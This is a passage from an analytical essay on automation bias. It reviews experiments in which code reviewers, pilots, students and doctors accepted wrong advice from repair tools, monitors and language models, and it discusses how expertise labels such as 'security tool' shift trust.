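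### A true label on a weak tool

The label deserved very little weight. Across the ten tools that Bui and colleagues tested on Vul4J, an average of 44% of the patches that passed the tests closed the flaw without breaking anything. Ten of SeqTrans's patches passed the tests. Four were correct, three closed the flaw but damaged other behaviour, and three left it open. That is about average, even though SeqTrans's training data included 61 of the 79 flaws, which should have helped it.

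SeqTrans did worse than the generic tools on the seven flaws in the experiment. Six of its seven patches were wrong, compared with 11 of the 27 from the generic tools. Each generic tool was also wrong less often than SeqTrans on the flaws it patched. Whichever generic tool carried the false label, the students who believed the label were directed to better patches, on average, than the students who were told the truth.

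The 17 switches from correct to wrong therefore came from accurate information, since SeqTrans was a security tool. The students went wrong by assuming that a specialised tool would be right more often. A rule against false advertising would not have prevented this, but telling them how accurate the tool was might have.

Even before the announcement, students also called 14% of SeqTrans's wrong patches correct, compared with 8% of the wrong patches from generic tools. Papotti and colleagues suggest that SeqTrans's edits may follow patterns that people expect in a security fix. If so, the look of the code can lead reviewers to accept a specialised tool's patches even when they don't know which tool wrote them, and an experiment measuring the effect of the tool's name has to hold the code constant.

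The order of the patches may also have influenced choices. Students adopted 104, 143, 115, 66 and 78 patches from the first through fifth positions, respectively. The researchers calculated that if students had gone down the list and taken the first patch that seemed correct, the counts would have been 132, 111, 114, 91 and 58. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers interpret it as a tendency to adopt earlier patches. But students chose the first patch less often than predicted and the last one more often, which fits that interpretation poorly. The calculation also uses one order for each flaw. If every student saw that order, the results can't show whether students favoured the second patch because of its position or its content.

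### The registered plan

The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before the experiment, so readers can check what changed. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022) set out five hypotheses in their registered report, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, and later tested the same five. They reported plainly that one failed on partially correct patches and that they could not confirm another, about true and false labels.

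Papotti and colleagues had not yet chosen the security tool when they registered the design. They planned to use at least one of SeqTrans and SEADER, whose developers had only just released the code. They dropped SEADER because it repairs only one kind of flaw, which left SeqTrans, and its patches were right in one of seven attempts. The researchers could not have known this at registration, but their plan had no rule for what to do in that case. They acknowledge the tool's poor performance as a limitation and explain that no other was available.

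The statistics changed in smaller ways. The plan specified the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, but the paper reports t-tests, explaining that they were more conservative and never led to a different conclusion. The plan also included equivalence tests but didn't give their limits. The limits in the paper are a common convention, so there is no particular reason to suspect them, but readers cannot verify that the researchers chose them before seeing the data.

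A more important problem is that the abstract combines two findings with different support. It reports a "significantly higher" number of switches "irrespective of correctness". The test in the paper covers the rise in adoption, but the claim about correctness rests on the diagram of switches, which the researchers call qualitative evidence. The registered hypothesis was that students would adopt more patches from known security tools after the announcement. It did not mention correctness, although the researchers wrote elsewhere in their plan that they were interested in whether people switch regardless of it.

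Papotti and colleagues wrote that they planned to repeat the experiment with more successful tools. For 2026, the conference profile *Aurora Papotti* lists a paper on showing reviewers only the relevant slice of a program and a tutorial on experimental design, but no replication.

### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would show reviewers one patch at a time and let them accept or reject it, as they would a pull request. Half the patches would be correct. The experiment would tell some reviewers that a patch came from a repair tool, and others that the same patch, with the same explanation, came from a repair tool specialised in security. The label would then be unrelated to whether the patch was correct or how appealing the code looked. Reviewers would decide only once, so a second look could not affect the result. They could also reject any patch, so the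 label could not act as a tie-breaker between bad options.

Reviewers would also rate the probability that each patch is correct, which would allow a proper estimate of sensitivity and criterion. They would estimate how often each kind of tool is right before the first patch and again after the last. A reviewer who accepts more labelled patches despite expecting both tools to be equally accurate is showing authority bias, whereas one who expects the security tool to be much better may only be misinformed.

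Each reviewer could see patches both with and without the label. Software researchers often use such crossover designs. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that these designs produce more data from the same people and account for differences between them, but introduce their own threats to validity. Here, a reviewer who has just seen three patches from a "security tool" might distrust the fourth because it lacks the label. The team that ran the Amsterdam experiment describes a partial remedy in *Addressing combinatorial experiments and scarcity of subjects* (Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha, 2024), which is to give each person a different piece of code every time and balance the order of conditions across people, so that learning effects cancel out. A further group could see only one kind of label throughout, to help detect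 distrust of unlabelled patches.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough reviewers. If people accept 40% of wrong patches without the label, an experiment needs about 385 judgments of wrong patches with the label and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If each reviewer judges twelve patches, three for each combination of label and correctness, that requires about 130 people. Detecting a 10-point difference between the label's effects on correct and wrong patches requires about 260. These figures treat every judgment as independent, so the true requirement could be higher. Massacci and colleagues note that experiments with even 50 people are far from common in this field.

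## Why people follow wrong automated advice: evidence from aviation and medicine

Psychologists studied why people act on wrong advice from machines long before the Amsterdam experiment. Since the early 1990s, they have tested pilots, students and doctors with automated aids designed to make errors. The researchers planted most of the errors themselves, so they knew when the advice was wrong.

### From advice to action

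Patch A, the fix for the invoice website that lacks a final slash, comes with an explanation of how it keeps requests inside the invoice folder, so the reviewer has an answer before thinking about the question. The natural response is to read the new line, compare it with the explanation and find that they agree. This takes attention away from the raw evidence, which is the paths the function can produce and how the check would treat each one. The fault shows up only in that evidence, for files in a neighbouring folder. A reviewer who never thinks of that case, or dismisses it, will merge the patch.

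Experiments with automated aids have found three ways people fail to use evidence that contradicts the aid. They check only part of the relevant information, look at the evidence without taking it in, or take it in but give it too little weight because the aid's advice conflicts with it. In signal detection terms, the first two reduce sensitivity, while the third is closer to a lower criterion for accepting the advice.

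In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias as problems of allocating attention. Attention is limited, and people with several things to do will take it from the task that seems to need it least, such as one for which a machine has already supplied an answer. Each time this does no visible harm, they have less reason to stop doing it. On this account, people can follow bad advice even if they aren't lazy and don't trust machines much.

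Merging Patch A is a commission error, but it may begin like an omission error, in which nobody looks because no alarm sounds. Patch A passed all its automatic checks, and a reviewer can take that as a sign that there is nothing left to find. A list of passed tests is similar to a machine's advice that a case is normal, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias in doctors is strongest when they receive such advice.

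### A monitor that was usually right

The cleanest measurements of both errors come from a laboratory experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it. On a screen that imitated part of a pilot's work, each student had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and press another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response.

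The monitor failed in 12 of the 100 events. In six it gave no prompt, and in six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students knew that the monitor could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not report the bottom-left figure (for wrong instructions) separately, but it can be calculated from the totals.

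| | Events | Correct without the monitor | Correct with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor worked properly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Monitor gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Monitor gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the monitor also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one of the 39 followed none.

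The monitor still helped overall. It added 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and led to about 6 fewer on the others. If students had behaved the same way with a worse monitor, it would have stopped helping once it failed in about one event in five. That threshold is only a rough guide, because students would probably have checked more if the monitor had failed that often. Both repair agents in the AI Cyber Challenge test had failure rates well above it.

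Students who thought the monitor made them more accurate, or felt they could leave the gauges and map to it, made more errors of both kinds. Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka describes this last correlation the other way round in her text, as if confidence in the monitor had protected people, but the figures in her table are for the estimated share of failures. The students answered these questions after the task, so their beliefs may have been a result of how they had used the monitor as well as a cause.

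A second experiment used 144 students, working alone or in pairs. On average they made 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type. Having a partner who shared responsibility for watching the instruments made no significant difference, although the partners also had arithmetic problems to solve. A second approver of a code fix probably can't be relied on to catch what the first one missed, at least if both read the same tool's explanation.

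Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft because students might care less than professionals. The pilots flew simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Skitka writes that a parallel study of two-person crews also found the bias among pilots, so training and experience with real aircraft evidently do not remove it.

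### Not looking, or not believing

When someone follows a wrong instruction from a machine, it is hard to tell from the outcome whether they missed the contrary evidence or saw it and trusted the machine more. In a simulator scenario that Mosier, Palmer and Degani used in 1992, automated devices indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments indicated that the other one was the problem. The crew had to choose which to shut down. A pilot who chose the wrong engine might never have read the gauges, or might have read them and thought they were faulty.

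Skitka turned this conflict into a written exercise for 70 students. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students made 18 choices, and before each one the researchers told them how often the computer and the gauges were right and whether an airport was close by. Scoring each choice as +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges gave an average of 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they chose each about equally often. A similar exercise with 69 students and a car's warning system gave an average of −0.01.

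Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they do not look at the other evidence, and that they weigh it sensibly when they do. The exercise supports this, but it showed students the gauge readings, removed the joystick and the time pressure, and gave exact reliability figures all at once, so any of these changes could have removed the bias. Individual leanings also averaged out to zero, although many students in the aircraft exercise consistently favoured one source over the other. In later experiments on automated aids, some people actively discounted evidence they had seen.

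The reliability figures may be the part most relevant to code review. If the students in the Amsterdam experiment had seen such a figure for SeqTrans, they might have weighed the label as sensibly as Skitka's students weighed the computer. The code itself is less like a gauge, because a reviewer can see all of it but still has to work out what it does, and can get that wrong.

### Doctors with the evidence in front of them

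A doctor reading a scan is in much the same position as a code reviewer, because both have the full evidence on screen but no instrument that can confirm the answer. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues covered research on automation bias, mostly involving software that supports clinical decisions, and documented how often the bias occurs and what affects it.

The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need. The article also reports that wrong alerts in prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues,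 2017) investigated this problem.

Much of the evidence comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray of the breast. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" hides several different causes of such errors and can lead to ineffective remedies. For example, one reader might skip an area because the software left it unmarked, while another might examine it carefully and then treat the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. Telling readers to be more vigilant could help the first reader, but it is less likely to help the second, who had already examined the area carefully.

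Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to make the system credible, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. The table shows how often they rated a mammogram correctly.

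| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that looked only at cases where the system was right could conclude that its junior radiologists were as good as its senior ones.

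These figures probably overstate the harm. The drop from one column to the other combines the loss of good advice with the effect of bad advice. To separate them, we need to know how the same radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without any suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been so difficult that the radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Wrong advice from language models

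In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it, compared with a baseline of 38.8% if they could not.

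Without the comparison, doctors would have appeared to adopt more than half of the wrong suggestions. The cases were deliberately hard, which raises the number of mistakes that doctors and software make in common. The difference attributable to seeing the suggestions was about 17 points and was not statistically significant, so the results are consistent with either a large effect or none. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

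Other research does find that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of simulated diagnosis with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without help.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the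 others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per case there, twice the average. Reading the recommendations was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted them, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still. But the comparison group received good advice, and no group worked without recommendations. As with the mammograms, part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the lack of good advice rather than from the influence of bad advice.

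The way a model presents its advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left the model's own errors in place. The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong. Where there are two figures, the lower is for wrong diagnoses that came with a correct explanation.

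| Output | Radiologists who gave the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 63.3% or 80.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning also produced the best results overall, 12.2 points above working alone. Radiologists who received the list gave the model's first choice even when it was wrong, although a list might be expected to prompt more independent thought. The formats are harder to compare than the random assignment suggests, because the groups were not responding to the same errors. The model's leading diagnosis was wrong in five of the 20 cases in one format, seven in another and four in the third. The figures also include radiologists who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone.

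Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closest to a reviewer who reads a patch with its explanation. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, showed them an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and let them change their minds. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was wrong in 48 cases that the physician had first answered correctly:

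| The physician's view of the cited sources | Kept the correct answer | Switched to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 8 | 15 |
| None did | 23 | 2 |

The physicians were hardly ever misled when the sources looked irrelevant, but usually were when a source seemed to support the advice. The sources may have persuaded them. But supportive sources weren't assigned at random, so a plausible wrong answer may have made physicians both more willing to switch and more likely to see the source as supportive. A second look at each question could also have changed some answers without any AI. Still, the physicians did check the evidence and found that it agreed with the advice, just as a reviewer can read Patch A's explanation and find that it agrees with the code.

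These studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which are much less capable than current models. Newer models would presumably give fewer wrong diagnoses, but there is no reason to assume that doctors would spot a larger share of those that remain.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Workload was the first influence researchers identified. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people whose automated monitor had constant reliability with people whose monitor alternated between more and less reliable periods. Those with the constant monitor caught far fewer of its failures, but only when they had other tasks at the same time. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when they are using a generally reliable system and doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

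*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it grows as the advice becomes harder to verify. The student with the joystick could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge, but a reviewer who doubts a security patch may have to trace how data moves through several files or write an exploit. Two reviewers who trust a tool equally could therefore check it at very different rates because one works on simpler code.

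Experience helps people resist wrong advice when it lets them judge the case themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the mammography results. Most students in the Amsterdam experiment had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so they were closer to the inexperienced radiologists. Professional security reviewers might reject a wrong patch more often, but the results for very experienced radiologists suggest that many would still accept it. A programmer with twenty years of experience but little security training may count as a non-specialist when reviewing a security fix.

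The more often an aid is right, the fewer chances people have to practise catching its errors, and the less each check seems to achieve. A more reliable tool may therefore make fewer errors while its users miss a larger share of them. The mammography experiment deliberately used this effect by presenting ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

The evidence on time pressure is limited. None of the language-model trials gave some doctors less time than others, so they cannot show how much time pressure affects doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors followed wrong advice even with about twelve minutes per case, which is generous for a short written description. The attentional account predicts that time pressure should make this worse, because people in a hurry have less attention available.

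### When people stop trusting the machine

Many studies have found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion. It is strongest in highly trained experts, including physicians. Experiments on automated aids have found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of good performance does.

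Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, because missing a real problem seems worse than a false alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) points out that this produces many false alarms and a "cry-wolf effect", in which people start to ignore the alarms. A security scanner that reports dozens of harmless lines can have the same effect on programmers, who may then overlook an alert about a real flaw.

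Aversion and automation bias can occur together. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found both among physicians using an AI agent, with over-reliance on wrong output at 23.9% and distrust of correct output at 4.6%, though the second figure is based on only five cases. Which error is more common seems to depend on whether people see the machine fail. They stop using an aid after watching it make an obvious mistake, but when they accept a wrong suggestion, they do not recognise it as a mistake.

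Feedback does not easily correct reliance on wrong advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw each outcome, which was enough to work out that both groups responded equally, but they struggled to learn this. No single patient can prove the system wrong when the treatment sometimes works and sometimes fails in both groups.

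Reviewers of security patches often get even less feedback. The incomplete fix in plexus-utils stayed in place for more than nine years before anyone corrected it, and during that time whoever approved it had no reason to become more careful. When a patch breaks a common feature, however, the fault will show up within hours. Reviewers may therefore learn to distrust a tool when its patches break features, while continuing to accept patches that break nothing but leave a vulnerability open.

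People who distrust automated advice don't always check it either. The students in Skitka's study thought the monitor's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. So a survey in which programmers express doubts about AI-written fixes is weak evidence of how closely they read them.

### When following the machine makes sense

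Some of these errors may be the price of a sensible policy. Checking takes time, and if an aid is nearly always right, most checks find nothing. A check is worth making when

```
chance that the advice is wrong
  × share of wrong advice that the check would catch
  × cost of acting on wrong advice    >    cost of the check
```

About 6% of the instructions from Skitka's monitor were wrong, and a look at the gauges would catch every one. Checking was therefore worthwhile if acting on a wrong instruction was at least 17 times as bad for the student as the effort of looking. Perhaps it wasn't that bad for students who were also operating a joystick and had nothing at stake. But that doesn't justify following the monitor after reading a gauge that contradicts it, because the students knew that the gauges were always right.

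Doctors have no infallible gauge to check advice against, so the case for following it can be stronger. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the cases the physicians saw. The physicians reached 82.6% with its help, so they would have scored higher by accepting every answer. By that measure they relied on it too little, even though they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 23 times, 17 of them when the AI was wrong. They would have gained more by telling good advice from bad, reaching 94% if they had accepted all the AI's correct answers and rejected all its wrong ones.

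The same calculation gives a different result for patches. Reading a patch is worthwhile whenever merging a bad one costs more than about four and a half times as much as the reading, if 38% of plausible patches are wrong, as Claude Code's were in the AI Cyber Challenge test, and a careful reading catches 60% of those. An open vulnerability can easily cost far more than that. Until a repair tool is much more accurate, accepting its patches unread is hard to justify as efficient.

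People can only follow this reasoning if they know roughly how often the advice is wrong, and the experiments often misled them about that. A radiologist with no prior opinion who sees a system read ten out of ten mammograms correctly should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. It was right on 70% of the next 40. Some of the trust that Dratsch and colleagues measured was therefore a reasonable response to a misleading sample. The students in the Amsterdam experiment had less evidence, because they had not seen SeqTrans get any patches right when they learned that it specialised in security.

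## How claims of expertise change the acceptance of advice

A reviewer who knows only that a patch comes from a "security tool" has a claim of expertise but no information about the tool's past performance. Such claims still change how people rate advice, and in several experiments they also changed how people acted on it. The size of the effect depends on what the labelled source is compared with and how well people can judge the advice themselves.

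### How a label works as a cue

A label is a cue, a quickly read fact that people use in place of one that takes longer to find out. Reviewers can't tell from a patch how often the tool that wrote it is right, so they infer its accuracy from the label, which names the tool's purpose. That inference can be wrong even when the label is true, as with SeqTrans.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model describes how people combine cues such as claimed expertise with the evidence. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to programmers deciding whether to trust code. People can process information systematically, by examining the content closely, or heuristically, by using a rule of thumb such as "specialists know their field". Systematic processing is slower but usually more accurate. Under the model's sufficiency principle, people stop examining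 the content once they are as confident as they want to be before deciding, and a credible source gives them part of that confidence in advance.

A small calculation shows how a claim of expertise affects a code review. Suppose a correct patch passes every check a reviewer makes, and a wrong patch passes each check half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the patch is correct. One reviewer starts out 50% sure that the patch is correct, while another believes a specialist label and starts out 75% sure.

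| | No label | Believes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Checks needed to be 90% sure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong patches that survive them | 6% | 25% |
| Checks needed to be 99% sure | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong patches that survive them | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If the label is accurate, the reviewer is right to stop after two checks, because about 8% of the patches they accept will be wrong, within the 10% they were willing to risk. If the tool is right only half the time, 20% of the accepted patches will be wrong, but the reviewer will be just as confident.

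The model therefore predicts that a label matters most to people who don't need to be very sure. With the label, a reviewer who needs to be 90% sure can skip half the checks, while one who needs to be 99% sure can skip only one in seven. The label should also matter more when the evidence is hard to read, because each check then adds little confidence. A reviewer may run out of time or skill before becoming as sure as they wanted, and the label is then much of the evidence they have. It can also affect how they read the code. According to Alarcon and colleagues, biases affect how people perceive information, so a reviewer who expects a good patch may read an ambiguous line as a sensible one.

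A source's good reputation can lead programmers to spend longer reading its code. In earlier experiments that Alarcon and colleagues summarise, programmers gave up sooner on code from a less reputable source. They spent longer on badly organised code if its source was reputable, and they came to trust it. Those programmers could abandon code that didn't seem worth the effort. A reviewer who has to decide about a patch may instead treat a good reputation as a reason to stop reading.

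### Specialist televisions and wine sellers

Some of the earliest evidence on specialist labels comes from an experiment by Nass, Reeves and Leshner, in which people watched the same news and entertainment segments on television. Some watched everything on a set with a sign calling it a "news and entertainment television". Others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". Reeves and Nass report in *The Media Equation* that people with the specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable. According to Stanford University News Service, the sets were identical, and only the researchers' description of each set's normal use differed.

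The television experiment is a cleaner demonstration of bias than most experiments on advice. A television, unlike a repair tool, has no part in producing what people are judging, so the sign gave viewers no reason to expect better reporting. But the experiment measured only opinions. It did not require viewers to act on the news or vary the accuracy of the segments.

In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, Yoon Jeon Koh and S. Shyam Sundar (2010) describe an experiment in which 140 people bought wine from a website with the help of a web agent, a program that recommends products. Giving the agent a specialist's title raised trust in the website and the product descriptions as well as in the agent. In code review, the name of a security tool could similarly make a patch's written explanation more believable.

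In a second experiment, with 124 people, Koh and Sundar (2010) separately varied whether the agent, the website and the computer were labelled as specialists. *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* reports that these labels affected trust and the time people took to decide on a purchase, and that the effect of one label depended on the others. Decision time measures behaviour, but it does not show whether people bought what the agent recommended. The experiment also could not test whether the labels made people choose worse, because there is no correct choice of wine.

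### The same aid, called an expert or a novice

Research on automated aids includes experiments in which the tasks have right answers. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes one that Dijkstra published in 1999. People decided three law cases after reading an attorney's notes, which were always right, and advice from an "expert" computer system, which was always wrong. They relied too much on the computer, and those who did so reported less mental effort, which fits the sufficiency principle. But the experiment did not test the same computer under a more modest label, so the word "expert" may not have caused the overreliance.

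In a 2007 study by Madhavan and Wiegmann, participants screened 200 simulated pieces of luggage for forbidden items with the help of an adviser. The adviser was either a person or a machine, the researchers presented it as either an expert or a novice, and its advice was right either 70% or 90% of the time. By Spain's account, people trusted the expert adviser more. When the automated adviser was right 70% of the time, people at first followed the "expert" machine more than the "novice", but the difference faded with practice, and by the end they followed the novice more.

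Among people whose machine was right 90% of the time, the machine labelled an expert seemed more reliable than the one labelled a novice. Among those whose machine was right 70% of the time, the novice seemed more reliable, although both had made the same number of errors. The expert label had set an expectation that the machine failed to meet. Mayer (2008), whose work Spain also reviews, found that high expectations of a warehouse management system increased people's dependence on it only during the first session. An inflated claim of expertise may therefore do most harm early on, if people find out when the advice was wrong. Reviewers of security patches often don't find out, so a false impression could last much longer.

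Spain's own experiment compared two descriptions of the same aid. Participants saw a simulated radar image for one second and decided whether it contained an enemy target. The aid always indicated that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. At each confidence level, exactly that percentage of images contained a target. Forty people read that "Super Contrast Detector" came from a top military research firm and set the standard in its field. Another 40 read that "Contrast Detector" came from a small technical college and fell short of the standard. The table shows the average results.

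| | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before using the aid (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust in each diagnosis (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Said "target" when the aid gave advice | 58% | 52% |
| Said "target" when there was none | 51% | 45% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The effect on trust was clear, and the effect on decisions was about six percentage points. People with the expert aid raised more false alarms, but their overall scores were no worse.

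By a rough estimate, the expert label increased acceptance of right and wrong suggestions about equally. Half of the images with advice contained a target. If false alarms were about as common with advice as without it, people correctly reported roughly 65% of targets with the expert aid and 59% with the novice aid. On the same assumption, sensitivity was about 0.35 in both groups, so the label seems to have made people more willing to say "target" without changing how well they told the images apart. That would explain why the scores did not differ, since the additional correct answers cancelled out the additional false alarms.

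The expert label had more influence when the images were poor, as the heuristic–systematic model predicts. With badly distorted images, people with the expert aid said "target" 82% of the time when the aid was 75% confident and 64% of the time when it was 50% confident. Spain calls this over-compliance because he takes the ideal rate to be the same as the aid's confidence. But a person who can make out nothing in the image, and who gains or loses one point per answer, does best by saying "target" every time the aid is 75% confident. At 50% confidence, either answer earns the same score on average. Part of the added compliance therefore did not lower people's expected scores.

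Spain expected the advantage of the expert label to shrink over the sessions, as it had in the luggage experiment, but found no significant evidence that it did. People complied less with both aids over time. One possible reason the advantage did not clearly shrink is that his aid never gave a definite answer that turned out to be wrong. An estimate of a 75% chance of a target allows for the quarter of cases in which there is none.

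Participants had read that one aid was state of the art and the other "relatively ineffective", so it was reasonable to treat the two differently at the start, and the results do not prove that they gave the label too much weight. However, the description still affected their decisions even though, unlike the students in the Amsterdam experiment, they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

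### Human or machine, and which human

Much more research has compared human advice with machine advice, and its results conflict. In an influential experiment on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people doing estimation and forecasting tasks moved their answers further towards advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. They also cite an experiment on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a "human".

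Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that earlier studies had compared algorithms with different kinds of people. They list 20 comparisons, with the words each used for the human and the algorithm. Ten found aversion to the algorithm, and in nine of those the human had a title or a qualification, such as "a physician", "a financial expert" or "a very well qualified person". Eight found appreciation, and in seven of those the human was another participant, a group of ordinary people or just "a human". In the eighth, the human was a doctor with a stated success rate of 75%, compared with 95% for a computer system. In related experiments by the same researchers that did not give these rates, people had preferred the doctor.

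To test the idea, Hou and Jung kept the advice the same and changed only the descriptions. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, saw a suggestion and could then revise their answer. The suggestion was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9, whoever it supposedly came from. Hou and Jung measured how far people moved towards it:

```
influence = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)
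```

An influence of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it. In the first experiment, the adviser was either an AI system with an impressive name or another online worker, and both had supposedly outscored most participants in an earlier test. The AI had more influence, 0.57 against 0.45. In the second experiment, the human adviser was described as a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine as an algorithm that averaged the answers of online workers. The humans then had more influence, 0.58 against 0.45, so changing the descriptions had turned appreciation of the algorithm into aversion to it.

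The third experiment compared six descriptions. After taking the advice, participants rated the adviser's competence on three 7-point scales. The last column gives the total.

| Description of the adviser | Influence | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI system that outscored most people | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer picked at random | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm that combines workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
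| Person picked at random | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Online worker who outscored most people | 0.41 | 14.0 |

Taken together, the three machines had about as much influence as the three humans. Influence varied almost three times as widely among the humans as among the machines, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences between the experts and the two other kinds of human remained significant. A researcher who had tested only two of the six descriptions could have reported appreciation, aversion or no difference, depending on the pair. Giving both advisers the same description did not solve this problem, because "outscored most people" evidently suggested more ability in an AI system than in an online worker.

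These results have two weaknesses. Hou and Jung kept only 212 of their 648 participants. Most of the others failed an attention check or gave erratic answers, but Hou and Jung also excluded people whose answers moved well away from the suggestion or far past it, so the sample depended partly on the behaviour under study. Participants also rated the source's competence after receiving its advice. Those who had just followed a suggestion had a reason to call its source competent, so the ratings may partly result from the influence that Hou and Jung use them to explain.

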